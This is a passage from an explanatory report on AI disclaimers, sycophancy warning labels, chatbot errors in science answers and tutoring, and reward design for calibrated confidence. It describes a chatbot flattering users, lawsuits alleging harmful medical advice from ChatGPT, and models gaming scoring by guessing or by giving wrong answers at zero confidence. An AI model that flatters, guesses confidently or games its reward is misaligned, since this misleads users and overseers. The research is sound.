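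The difference between the tasks may come from what people could check. People can find the flaw in an argument by rereading a logic question, but they can't see the beans in the middle of a jar by looking longer at a photograph. A layperson asking about a drug interaction is closer to the second case, because thinking harder won't reveal whether the drugs interact. They need a source to consult or someone to ask, which a generic reminder to verify the answer doesn't provide.

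Disclaimers seem to have less effect on people's opinions of a text. *Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) describes three experiments in which people read scientific information attributed to an AI, or to an AI working with a human. The type of disclaimer did not affect how they judged the text in any of them, and it had only small effects on how they judged the author. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer made no difference. Notices that described the AI's strengths, or even its limitations, raised credibility ratings.

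### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Companies could also label a specific fault, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

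One group saw no label, while the others saw one of three labels in a banner throughout the conversation. The shortest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third added that this behaviour harms relationships and well-being. The shortest label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

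The table gives the effects of the other two labels in standard deviations, compared with no label. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning plus its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
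| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Only the changes in the first three rows were statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. They suggest that a warning affects people's deliberate judgement of the system, while flattery works by making them feel understood, a feeling the labels did not change.

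The title of their paper claims more than the data support. The drop in people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09) is nearly as large as the drop in perceived objectivity (−0.11), so the contrast between opinion and influence rests on small differences. The researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and three of the four intervals in the last two rows extend beyond that in the helpful direction. A small benefit is therefore possible, but not a large one. Even the effects on trust were small.

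The label "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" gives users no way to tell whether they are wrong this time, which is what they most need to know, and most people would rather think they are right. When a user describes an argument with someone, a chatbot that asks how the other person saw it might do more good than any banner.

### Whether honesty about limits backfires

A disclaimer might make people trust an answer more if it makes the assistant seem honest. Todkar (2026) claims to have found signs of this in an exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap: How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions*. Fifty-two people, most of them highly educated, rated short texts about money, health or AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top.

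Todkar's data don't support the claim that disclaimers create overconfidence. Testing it would require comparing people's trust in texts with and without a disclaimer, and the paper reports no such comparison. It also doesn't measure whether people trusted wrong information. The claim rests on participants' written comments, including one that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

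The study asked people to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.40 for the bold version, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for the small one, and the differences were not significant. People who had seen no disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.12, so the question evidently measured something other than the disclaimer's influence.

Disclaimers could plausibly make people overconfident, but nobody has shown that they generally do. Henestrosa and Kimmerle's notice about limitations raised credibility, and one of Bickmore and colleagues' participants liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another participant dismissed it as a way for the company to cover itself.

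### What chatbots can borrow from product labels

Researchers have studied product warnings for decades. Psychologist Michael Wogalter and others describe a series of steps that a warning has to get through, which Todkar summarises as noticing, understanding and acting. People also have to believe that the warning applies to them. They may understand it but discount it because the rest of the message looks useful.

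A warning works only if the user completes every step from noticing it to acting on it. Suppose 60% of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, half of those believe it applies to them, and half of those act on it. Only 12% of all users would do what it says (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). In this example, a brighter banner that everyone noticed would raise the total to just 20%.

Design matters most in getting users to notice a warning. A warning below the answer is easier to miss than one inside it, where the user is already reading. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticised Google for not displaying prominently enough the warning that its AI-generated medical advice may be wrong.

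People respond less and less to even a prominent notice when they keep seeing it, especially if nothing bad follows. Psychologists call this habituation. Bickmore and colleagues cite research in which people who knew a product well paid less attention to its warnings. Some of their own participants said they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

The experiments with disclaimers were too short to measure whether the effect fades with repetition. Participants heard the notice twice in Bickmore and colleagues' study and saw it four times in Bo and colleagues' study. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day would see it more than 1,800 times a year. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade and think disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best.

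A fixed label on a bottle of bleach can name the exact danger and what to do if someone swallows it, because the contents are always the same. A chatbot might explain a recipe in one reply and a drug dose in the next, and no fixed disclaimer can name the danger in both. The closest equivalent to the bleach label is a hazard warning written for the particular answer.

### What the law asks of a notice

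Companies also write notices for legal reasons. Some laws require them to tell users that they are talking to an AI. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires this disclosure for companion chatbots if a reasonable person might mistake them for a human. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, scheduled a broader disclosure requirement to begin in August 2026.

A notice that the user is talking to an AI protects someone who might otherwise think they are messaging a nurse. It does little for someone who opened ChatGPT knowing it is an AI, which may be why the shortest label in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect. Legislators who want people to question an AI's advice can't rely on such a notice.

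Other laws cover medical uses of AI. California's AB 489, which also took effect in January 2026, bars companies from using titles, phrases or design features that falsely imply that an AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. An older California law, AB 3030, requires clinics that send patients clinical messages written by generative AI to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Most chatbot disclaimers don't give users a next step like this.

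A company can obey a ban on false titles and still be accused of practising medicine through its chatbot. The Winters lawsuit accuses OpenAI of doing so without a licence, according to CBS News. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another suit, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

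A company can use terms of service like OpenAI's to argue that the user knew the limits of the product, but a disclaimer isn't a complete defence. In the UK, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. California's civil code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. Courts have yet to settle how such rules apply to chatbots, and Reis and colleagues say it is unclear how responsibility for harm is divided between developers, institutions and users.

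A warning written for a court is unlikely to be the one a patient needs. The company can display its legal notice outside the reply, so that it takes no space from the answer. If someone asks how to come off a seizure medicine, the reply can then begin: "Don't lower the dose on your own. Cutting it too quickly can cause fatal seizures. Keep taking your usual dose, and call your prescribing doctor to ask whether and how to reduce it."

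## Strength of evidence in science answers and errors in teaching

A user who asks whether coffee protects the brain, or who wants help with physics homework, mostly needs to know what is true and how firmly to believe it, while someone who asks how to come off a seizure medicine needs to know what to do next. To answer science and homework questions well, an assistant has to convey both how strong the evidence is and how likely its own answer is to be right.

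### Well-remembered claims with weak evidence

Suppose only one experiment, with 30 participants, has tested whether the smell of peppermint makes people type faster, and hundreds of websites covered it. A model trained on those websites will probably describe the result correctly every time, so its repeated answers will agree and it will look certain. But an experiment that small can easily produce such a result by chance, so nobody knows whether peppermint affects typing speed.

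The boiling point of an uncommon solvent is the reverse case. Chemists have measured it many times and agree on the answer, but few web pages mention it, so the model may give the figure for a similar compound instead. A better reply would give the figure and add, "This value is well established, but I may have misremembered it, so I'd check it in a chemistry handbook before relying on it." It would be wrong to write that scientists aren't sure.

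For the peppermint question, the assistant can write "in one small experiment, people typed faster" or "peppermint makes you type faster". The evidence the model has learned supports only the first. Comparing repeated answers won't necessarily reveal the overstatement, because the model may write the second sentence every time.

Chatbots can pass on published claims that have no evidence behind them. In 2024, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how they put fabricated studies online about red, irritated eyes from too much screen time. The papers named a university that doesn't exist, and one line read "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were bringing up the disease when users described their symptoms, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*.

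### Summaries that drop a study's limits

Studies usually state whom they tested and for how long, but a chatbot can omit those details when it summarises a study. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

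One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". This summary omits the trial's short length and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it calls the drug safe although the abstract's conclusion didn't mention safety. One plain sentence can include both limits: "Over 26 weeks, young people with type 2 diabetes had better blood sugar control on weekly dulaglutide than on a placebo, but their body mass index didn't change."

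Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, for instance, the figure for the models would be about 68%, which is a little over twice as often, not 4.85 times. The experts' summaries were not statistically significantly broader than the articles, but press officers who want attention for a study might have done worse.

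Most of the models did worse when asked to be accurate. Among the models tested with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts had one.

| | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
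|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Nobody knows why this happened. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest it may resemble what happens when someone tells you not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that. A more specific request might work better, such as "say who took part, how long the study lasted and what the treatment was compared with". Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense. Setting the randomness of the output to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but most chat apps don't let users change that setting.

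Two of their conclusions are weaker than they look. They report that newer models tended to do worse, but when given a plain request, DeepSeek (46%) and ChatGPT-4.5 (41%) both did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. They also recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, only one summary fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the originals was barely significant.

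Some of the changes they counted are also harmless. Changing "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause more extra heartbeats" does broaden the claim, but a person deciding whether to have a cup wants to know about the present. The present tense does little harm if the assistant also mentions that the finding comes from one trial.

Tests of newer models are few and measure slightly different skills. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested whether models could turn papers into briefs for policymakers and judge claims against the papers. Leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported, so having a model check its own summary may not catch overstatements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret broad claims like those in the summaries. It raises the possibility that models use such claims too often because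 they overestimate how credible they are. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of summaries on the best models of late 2026.

### Settled questions and disputed ones

False balance means presenting a settled question as open. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism, which had said that studies showed no connection. Axios (2025) reported that the new page says "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Studies can show that any effect must be smaller than some size, but they cannot rule out every possible effect, so one could write a similar sentence about almost any medicine or food, however safe.

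On a settled question, the assistant should state the answer firmly. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes a researcher who praised GPT-4 for replying that there is "no credible scientific evidence" of a link between vaccines and autism. If the user has read the CDC page, the assistant can also explain why "not ruled out" is a weak statement.

False certainty is the opposite mistake. If a pupil asks what killed off the mammoths, the assistant shouldn't just answer "hunters". Researchers agree that the climate warmed and that people hunted mammoths, but disagree about how much each contributed. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, lists this kind of mistake as "false consensus", presenting one view as universal. The assistant should say which part is in dispute so that the pupil doesn't conclude that scientists know nothing about mammoths.

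Users can also build false certainty into a question. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and his colleagues asked five chatbots questions on subjects prone to misinformation, including "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" A good answer would start by questioning the benefits and warning that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, and 19.6% highly so. The questions were meant to be difficult and the chatbots are now old, so current assistants probably do much better on ordinary questions.

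A chatbot restricted to official sources will still repeat whatever mistakes those sources contain. The White House launched America.gov in September 2026 with a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC.

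Her test is a useful check on particular answers but can't measure how often the chatbot is wrong. Even if she had picked the 37 questions at random, a score of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The chatbot's answers also varied between users and over time. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users got an answer about the election while others got a refusal. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, then stopped answering certain political questions. Testers therefore need to record the date and ask each question several times.

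### Experiments at home and in school

A science answer can also put someone in physical danger. Suppose a parent asks how to make fog with dry ice for a birthday party. An assistant could explain correctly that dry ice is frozen carbon dioxide and that warm water makes it smoke, and the parent might then put some in a bottle and screw on the lid. A more useful answer would be:

"Open a window and put a few pieces of dry ice in an open bowl of warm water. Use tongs or thick insulated gloves, because dry ice is about −78 °C and can freeze your skin. Never seal it in a bottle or jar, since the gas can make the container explode. Keep children and pets away, because the gas collects near the floor and can suffocate them."

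The protective steps are part of the instructions, so the parent reads them before touching the ice. A closing reminder to "be careful with chemicals" would apply to any experiment and wouldn't mention the lid. Similarly, water poured into strong acid can boil and spit, so a school chemistry instruction can include the warning in the method: "Pour the acid slowly into the water, never the water into the acid."

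Sometimes the danger depends on something the assistant can't see. Hydrogen peroxide from a pharmacy is often 3%, but stronger solutions can burn skin, so an assistant helping with a foam experiment should ask the user to read the percentage off the bottle. Refusing does little good, except for the few requests that could help someone build a weapon, because the user can find the experiment in a video that may leave out the warnings.

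*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests whether models can reason about hazards in real laboratory procedures, including what to do when something goes wrong. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests AI systems that plan physical work in laboratories, where hazards such as transparent glassware are hard to see and mistakes are often irreversible. Both concern laboratories, which have fume hoods and trained supervisors that a home kitchen lacks. There seems to be no good test of whether assistants include the right precautions for home experiments, or of whether families follow them.

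### How often tutors err, and who notices

Students are badly placed to catch a tutor's mistakes because they are asking about things they haven't learned yet. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students. The model had the correct answers in front of it, but 167 of its 2,389 comments (7%) still contained errors, an average of two or three per student. Some errors were "silent", meaning they could teach a misconception without the student noticing.

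A tutor can also miss a student's mistake if the final answer is right. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied such cases in real answers from a mathematics platform. A leading language model detected 84% of them, compared with 57% for a smaller model trained for the task. But even the best model raised about four false alarms for every real misconception it found, so a teacher would have to check every answer it flagged.

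The clearest evidence on whether learners notice a chatbot's errors comes from an experiment with 177 college students and adult learners. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. Participants had an online textbook, could search the internet, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and those who saw errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't.

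Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less caught more errors. Non-native English speakers and people who had rarely used chatbots reported fewer errors. Practice scores fell more among women and people with less prior knowledge. The design was quasi-experimental, so some of the gap between the groups may come from differences between their members, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests that students use chatbots for revision rather than for learning a concept for the first time.

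*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave 252 learners 12 maths problems and randomly assigned each learner to get no feedback or feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Those whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, and the researchers think they learned by noticing the errors and working out what was wrong.

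Feedback that is always wrong is easier to distrust than feedback that is occasionally wrong. A tutor that is wrong half the time is closer to a real one, but the group that received such feedback didn't improve significantly. The post-test also repeated the pre-test questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems. Occasional errors planted in an otherwise convincing chatbot are closer to what students face, and the harm in that case was large.

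Students may also forgive errors too easily. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with one tutor presented as human and another presented as AI. They usually explained away or played down a tutor's mistakes, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them. One student who noticed that the AI had accepted a wrong answer said, "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess". An assistant should still admit its mistakes, but also show the student which earlier steps depended on the error.

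### Whether uncertainty cues help learners

In a second experiment, Li, Song and colleagues (2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Like the randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment, constant hedging doesn't show people which answers to doubt. Shorter replies helped learners spot errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more.

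Hedging only the doubtful step might work better, for example by saying "I'm not certain this formula applies to small samples, so check the conditions in your textbook". Checking them is also good practice for the student. No controlled study seems to have tested whether selective hedging improves learning.

### Withholding an answer in order to teach

A tutor may also decline to give an answer it knows, because students often learn more by working it out. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this with 400 adults who practised setting up equations. After a mistake, some saw a simple correction, others read a general or personalised explanation, and the rest talked to a language model that guided them to the answer with questions. The researchers included the simple correction because people can learn a lot from practice and corrections alone, and a tutor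 that asks questions is only worthwhile if it improves on that.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, in UK classrooms. After a mistake, 65.4% of students who received a prewritten hint got the problem right on their second attempt, compared with 91.2% of those who chatted with a human tutor. Students who chatted with LearnLM did about as well as those with human tutors. Experts supervised LearnLM's sessions, so the trial doesn't show how it would do unsupervised.

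A scoring guide in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) rates AI tutors separately on whether they avoid false statements and whether they let students find the answer themselves. A reply that gives away the solution too early scores badly even if it is correct. By that standard, a tutor does its job when it holds back an answer it could give, which is different from abstaining because it is too unsure to answer.

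Students can't tell whether a tutor is holding back an answer or is unsure of it unless the tutor says so. "I know how this ends, but try the next step first" shows them that the answer is available and worth working for. "I'm not sure about this step, so let's check it against your textbook" shows them that they shouldn't rely on the tutor. If a tutor pretends to be puzzled to get students thinking, they may later mistake its real doubt for a teaching trick.

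Guiding questions don't protect students from a tutor's errors. If the tutor asks "What do you get when you divide both sides by 4?" when the student should divide by 3, the student will reach a wrong answer and may trust it more because they worked it out themselves. In practical chemistry, a tutor should never hold back a safety step for the student to discover.

### Children

Children have even less knowledge to check an answer against. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied young learners who showed Gemini their work in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, and talked to it about their tasks. The researchers classified 1,170 of its classroom replies. In 555 of them the child's work contained an error, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two-thirds. In another 48 replies it pointed out an error that didn't exist. One uncorrected mistake may account for several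 of these replies, so Gemini didn't necessarily miss two-thirds of all mistakes. But a child told that the blocks are now in the right place has little reason to check them again.

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group saw only an instruction to read his messages carefully. Both groups got the same hints, which contained no errors.

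Pupils who had read the warning that hints might be wrong asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. They made about as many errors and took about as long as the others. The extra requests are odd, but perhaps pupils wanted a second hint to check the first, or perhaps the warning made them less sure of themselves. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so nobody knows whether the warning affected what they learned. The study also can't show whether warned pupils would catch a real mistake.

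*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) had children build their own chatbots. If a child's instructions were vague or inconsistent, the system secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. The errors stopped once the instructions were good enough. This design lets researchers watch how children respond to errors, but it could teach children that a chatbot with clear instructions is always right.

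Younger children may judge a source by its type rather than by the explanations it gives. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* found that children aged four to six preferred asking a voice assistant science questions to asking another child. They also trusted the assistant's explanations more, even when these were circular, as in "it rains because water falls from the sky".

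But even preschoolers can learn to doubt a confident speaker. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, they sided with a confident person over a hesitant one 58.8% of the time when they knew nothing else about either speaker. The figure fell to about 40% when they had already seen the confident person get familiar animals wrong. The speakers were people, not chatbots. A child who asks a chatbot about black holes may never be able to notice its mistakes, so a parent or teacher could start by having the child ask it about something they know well.

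## Training models to state calibrated uncertainty

How sure a model sounds depends largely on how its developer scored its answers during training. A user who catches a chatbot in a confident mistake may learn to doubt it, but a better-trained model would have sounded less sure of that answer.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. However small the chance, guessing never scores worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests of language models work this way. Developers keep the methods and models that do well on these tests, so they end up with models that guess.

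A model that guesses can score higher on accuracy than one that often abstains, even if it makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

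Cleaner training text wouldn't stop models from getting facts wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only learned to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline such questions, but only if that training rewards declining more than guessing.

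The remedy is an old one from school exams. Let a wrong answer cost L points and abstaining earn 0. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × L

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = t ÷ (1 − t), answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right, p, is above the chosen threshold t. This is because the expected score is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, while one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2.

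AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected net score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. That threshold is far too low for a question about a dose.

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model with and without a simple check, in which it answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. When a wrong answer lost one point and the question included this penalty, the check raised every score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Ordinary scoring also penalized Claude Opus 4.5's existing caution. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the researchers instructed it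 to always make its best guess.

Stating the penalty wasn't enough, though. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They overestimated how likely they were to be right. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

### A reward for accurate confidence

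In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers who train models to reason usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and used this reward:

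y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence, so the model's expected reward is highest, at p², when it states q = p. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60%, 0.27 when it states 30%, and 0.20 when it states 100%.

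The scoring still rewards accuracy, because p² grows with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, so there is no incentive to choose a worse answer whose chances are easier to judge.

A calibrated number is also more flexible than a fixed penalty, because the developer can have the same model answer trivia when it is at least 50% sure but answer questions about doses only when it is at least 95% sure.

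Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

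| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

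When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, its calibration error was lower than that of every alternative but still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

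The RLCR model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but this explains only a little of the improvement. When the model rewarded for right answers was prompted to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Without any analysis, the RLCR model's error was 0.09. Developers therefore can't get most of the benefit from a better prompt.

### Rewards that teach models to fail

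Without the y at the start of the reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the y, and the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

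Keeping the y term isn't always enough. If the developer doubles the confidence penalty, an honest model's expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then scores higher by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The table shows how this affected accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
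|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the confidence penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Tan and colleagues treat this as a failure, but a health app might want a model that declines questions it would probably get wrong. However, the effect was hard to control. On one set of maths problems, the doubled penalty made the model fail nearly every problem, including easy ones. The model rewarded for right answers solved those easy problems 53% of the time. On another set, the doubled penalty did no harm. A developer who wants abstention should reward it directly, with a chosen threshold.

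Tan and colleagues also prove that calibration rewards and exam penalties are two forms of the same idea. Suppose a model is asked one question under every threshold t from 0 to 1, with a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer, and counts as answering whenever its stated confidence q is above t. If the scores are averaged with a weight of 2(1 − t) for each threshold, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², which is exactly the RLCR reward.

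Other weights produce rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the direction the theory predicts. A developer of a medical assistant might prefer a model that leans towards underconfidence. But the reward that favoured underconfidence most also cut accuracy on the easy maths problems from 53% to 33%.

### Better targets for confidence

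Marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-known fact. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model for stating a number close to its estimated probability of error. To estimate that probability, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted this difference into the estimate using a separate set of answers marked right or wrong. After training, the model can state its uncertainty without repeated sampling.

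On trivia questions like those in training, this method had a calibration error of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a reward based on the Brier score. On school maths problems, which the model hadn't trained on, its error was 3.2%, compared with 33.3% for the Brier-based reward. The two methods were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, so only calibration improved. The researchers tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Like sampling, the method can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

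A single answer with a single number can also leave out what the user most needs to know. A patient with a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen might have a kidney stone or appendicitis. If the model's only answer is a 60% chance of a kidney stone, the patient can't tell whether appendicitis is likely enough to need a trip to hospital. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained a model to list three different diagnoses in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of plausible diagnoses minus the average Brier score.

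Compared with sampling the RLCR model three times, this raised the score for plausible diagnoses from 0.65 to 0.77 and used less than half as much text. However, the share of cases in which the top diagnosis was right fell from 55% to 43%. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when an assistant has to decide whether to warn someone, since a dangerous illness can justify a warning even when it isn't the most likely explanation.

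A model's percentages can leave no room for answers it didn't list. In one sample reply about an underweight patient who had a fever and was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which left nothing for other causes such as lung cancer. Puri and colleagues noticed the same problem on HotpotQA questions with missing facts, where the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100% even though the right answer was usually not among the three. The calibration error for its top answer there was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that gave one answer.

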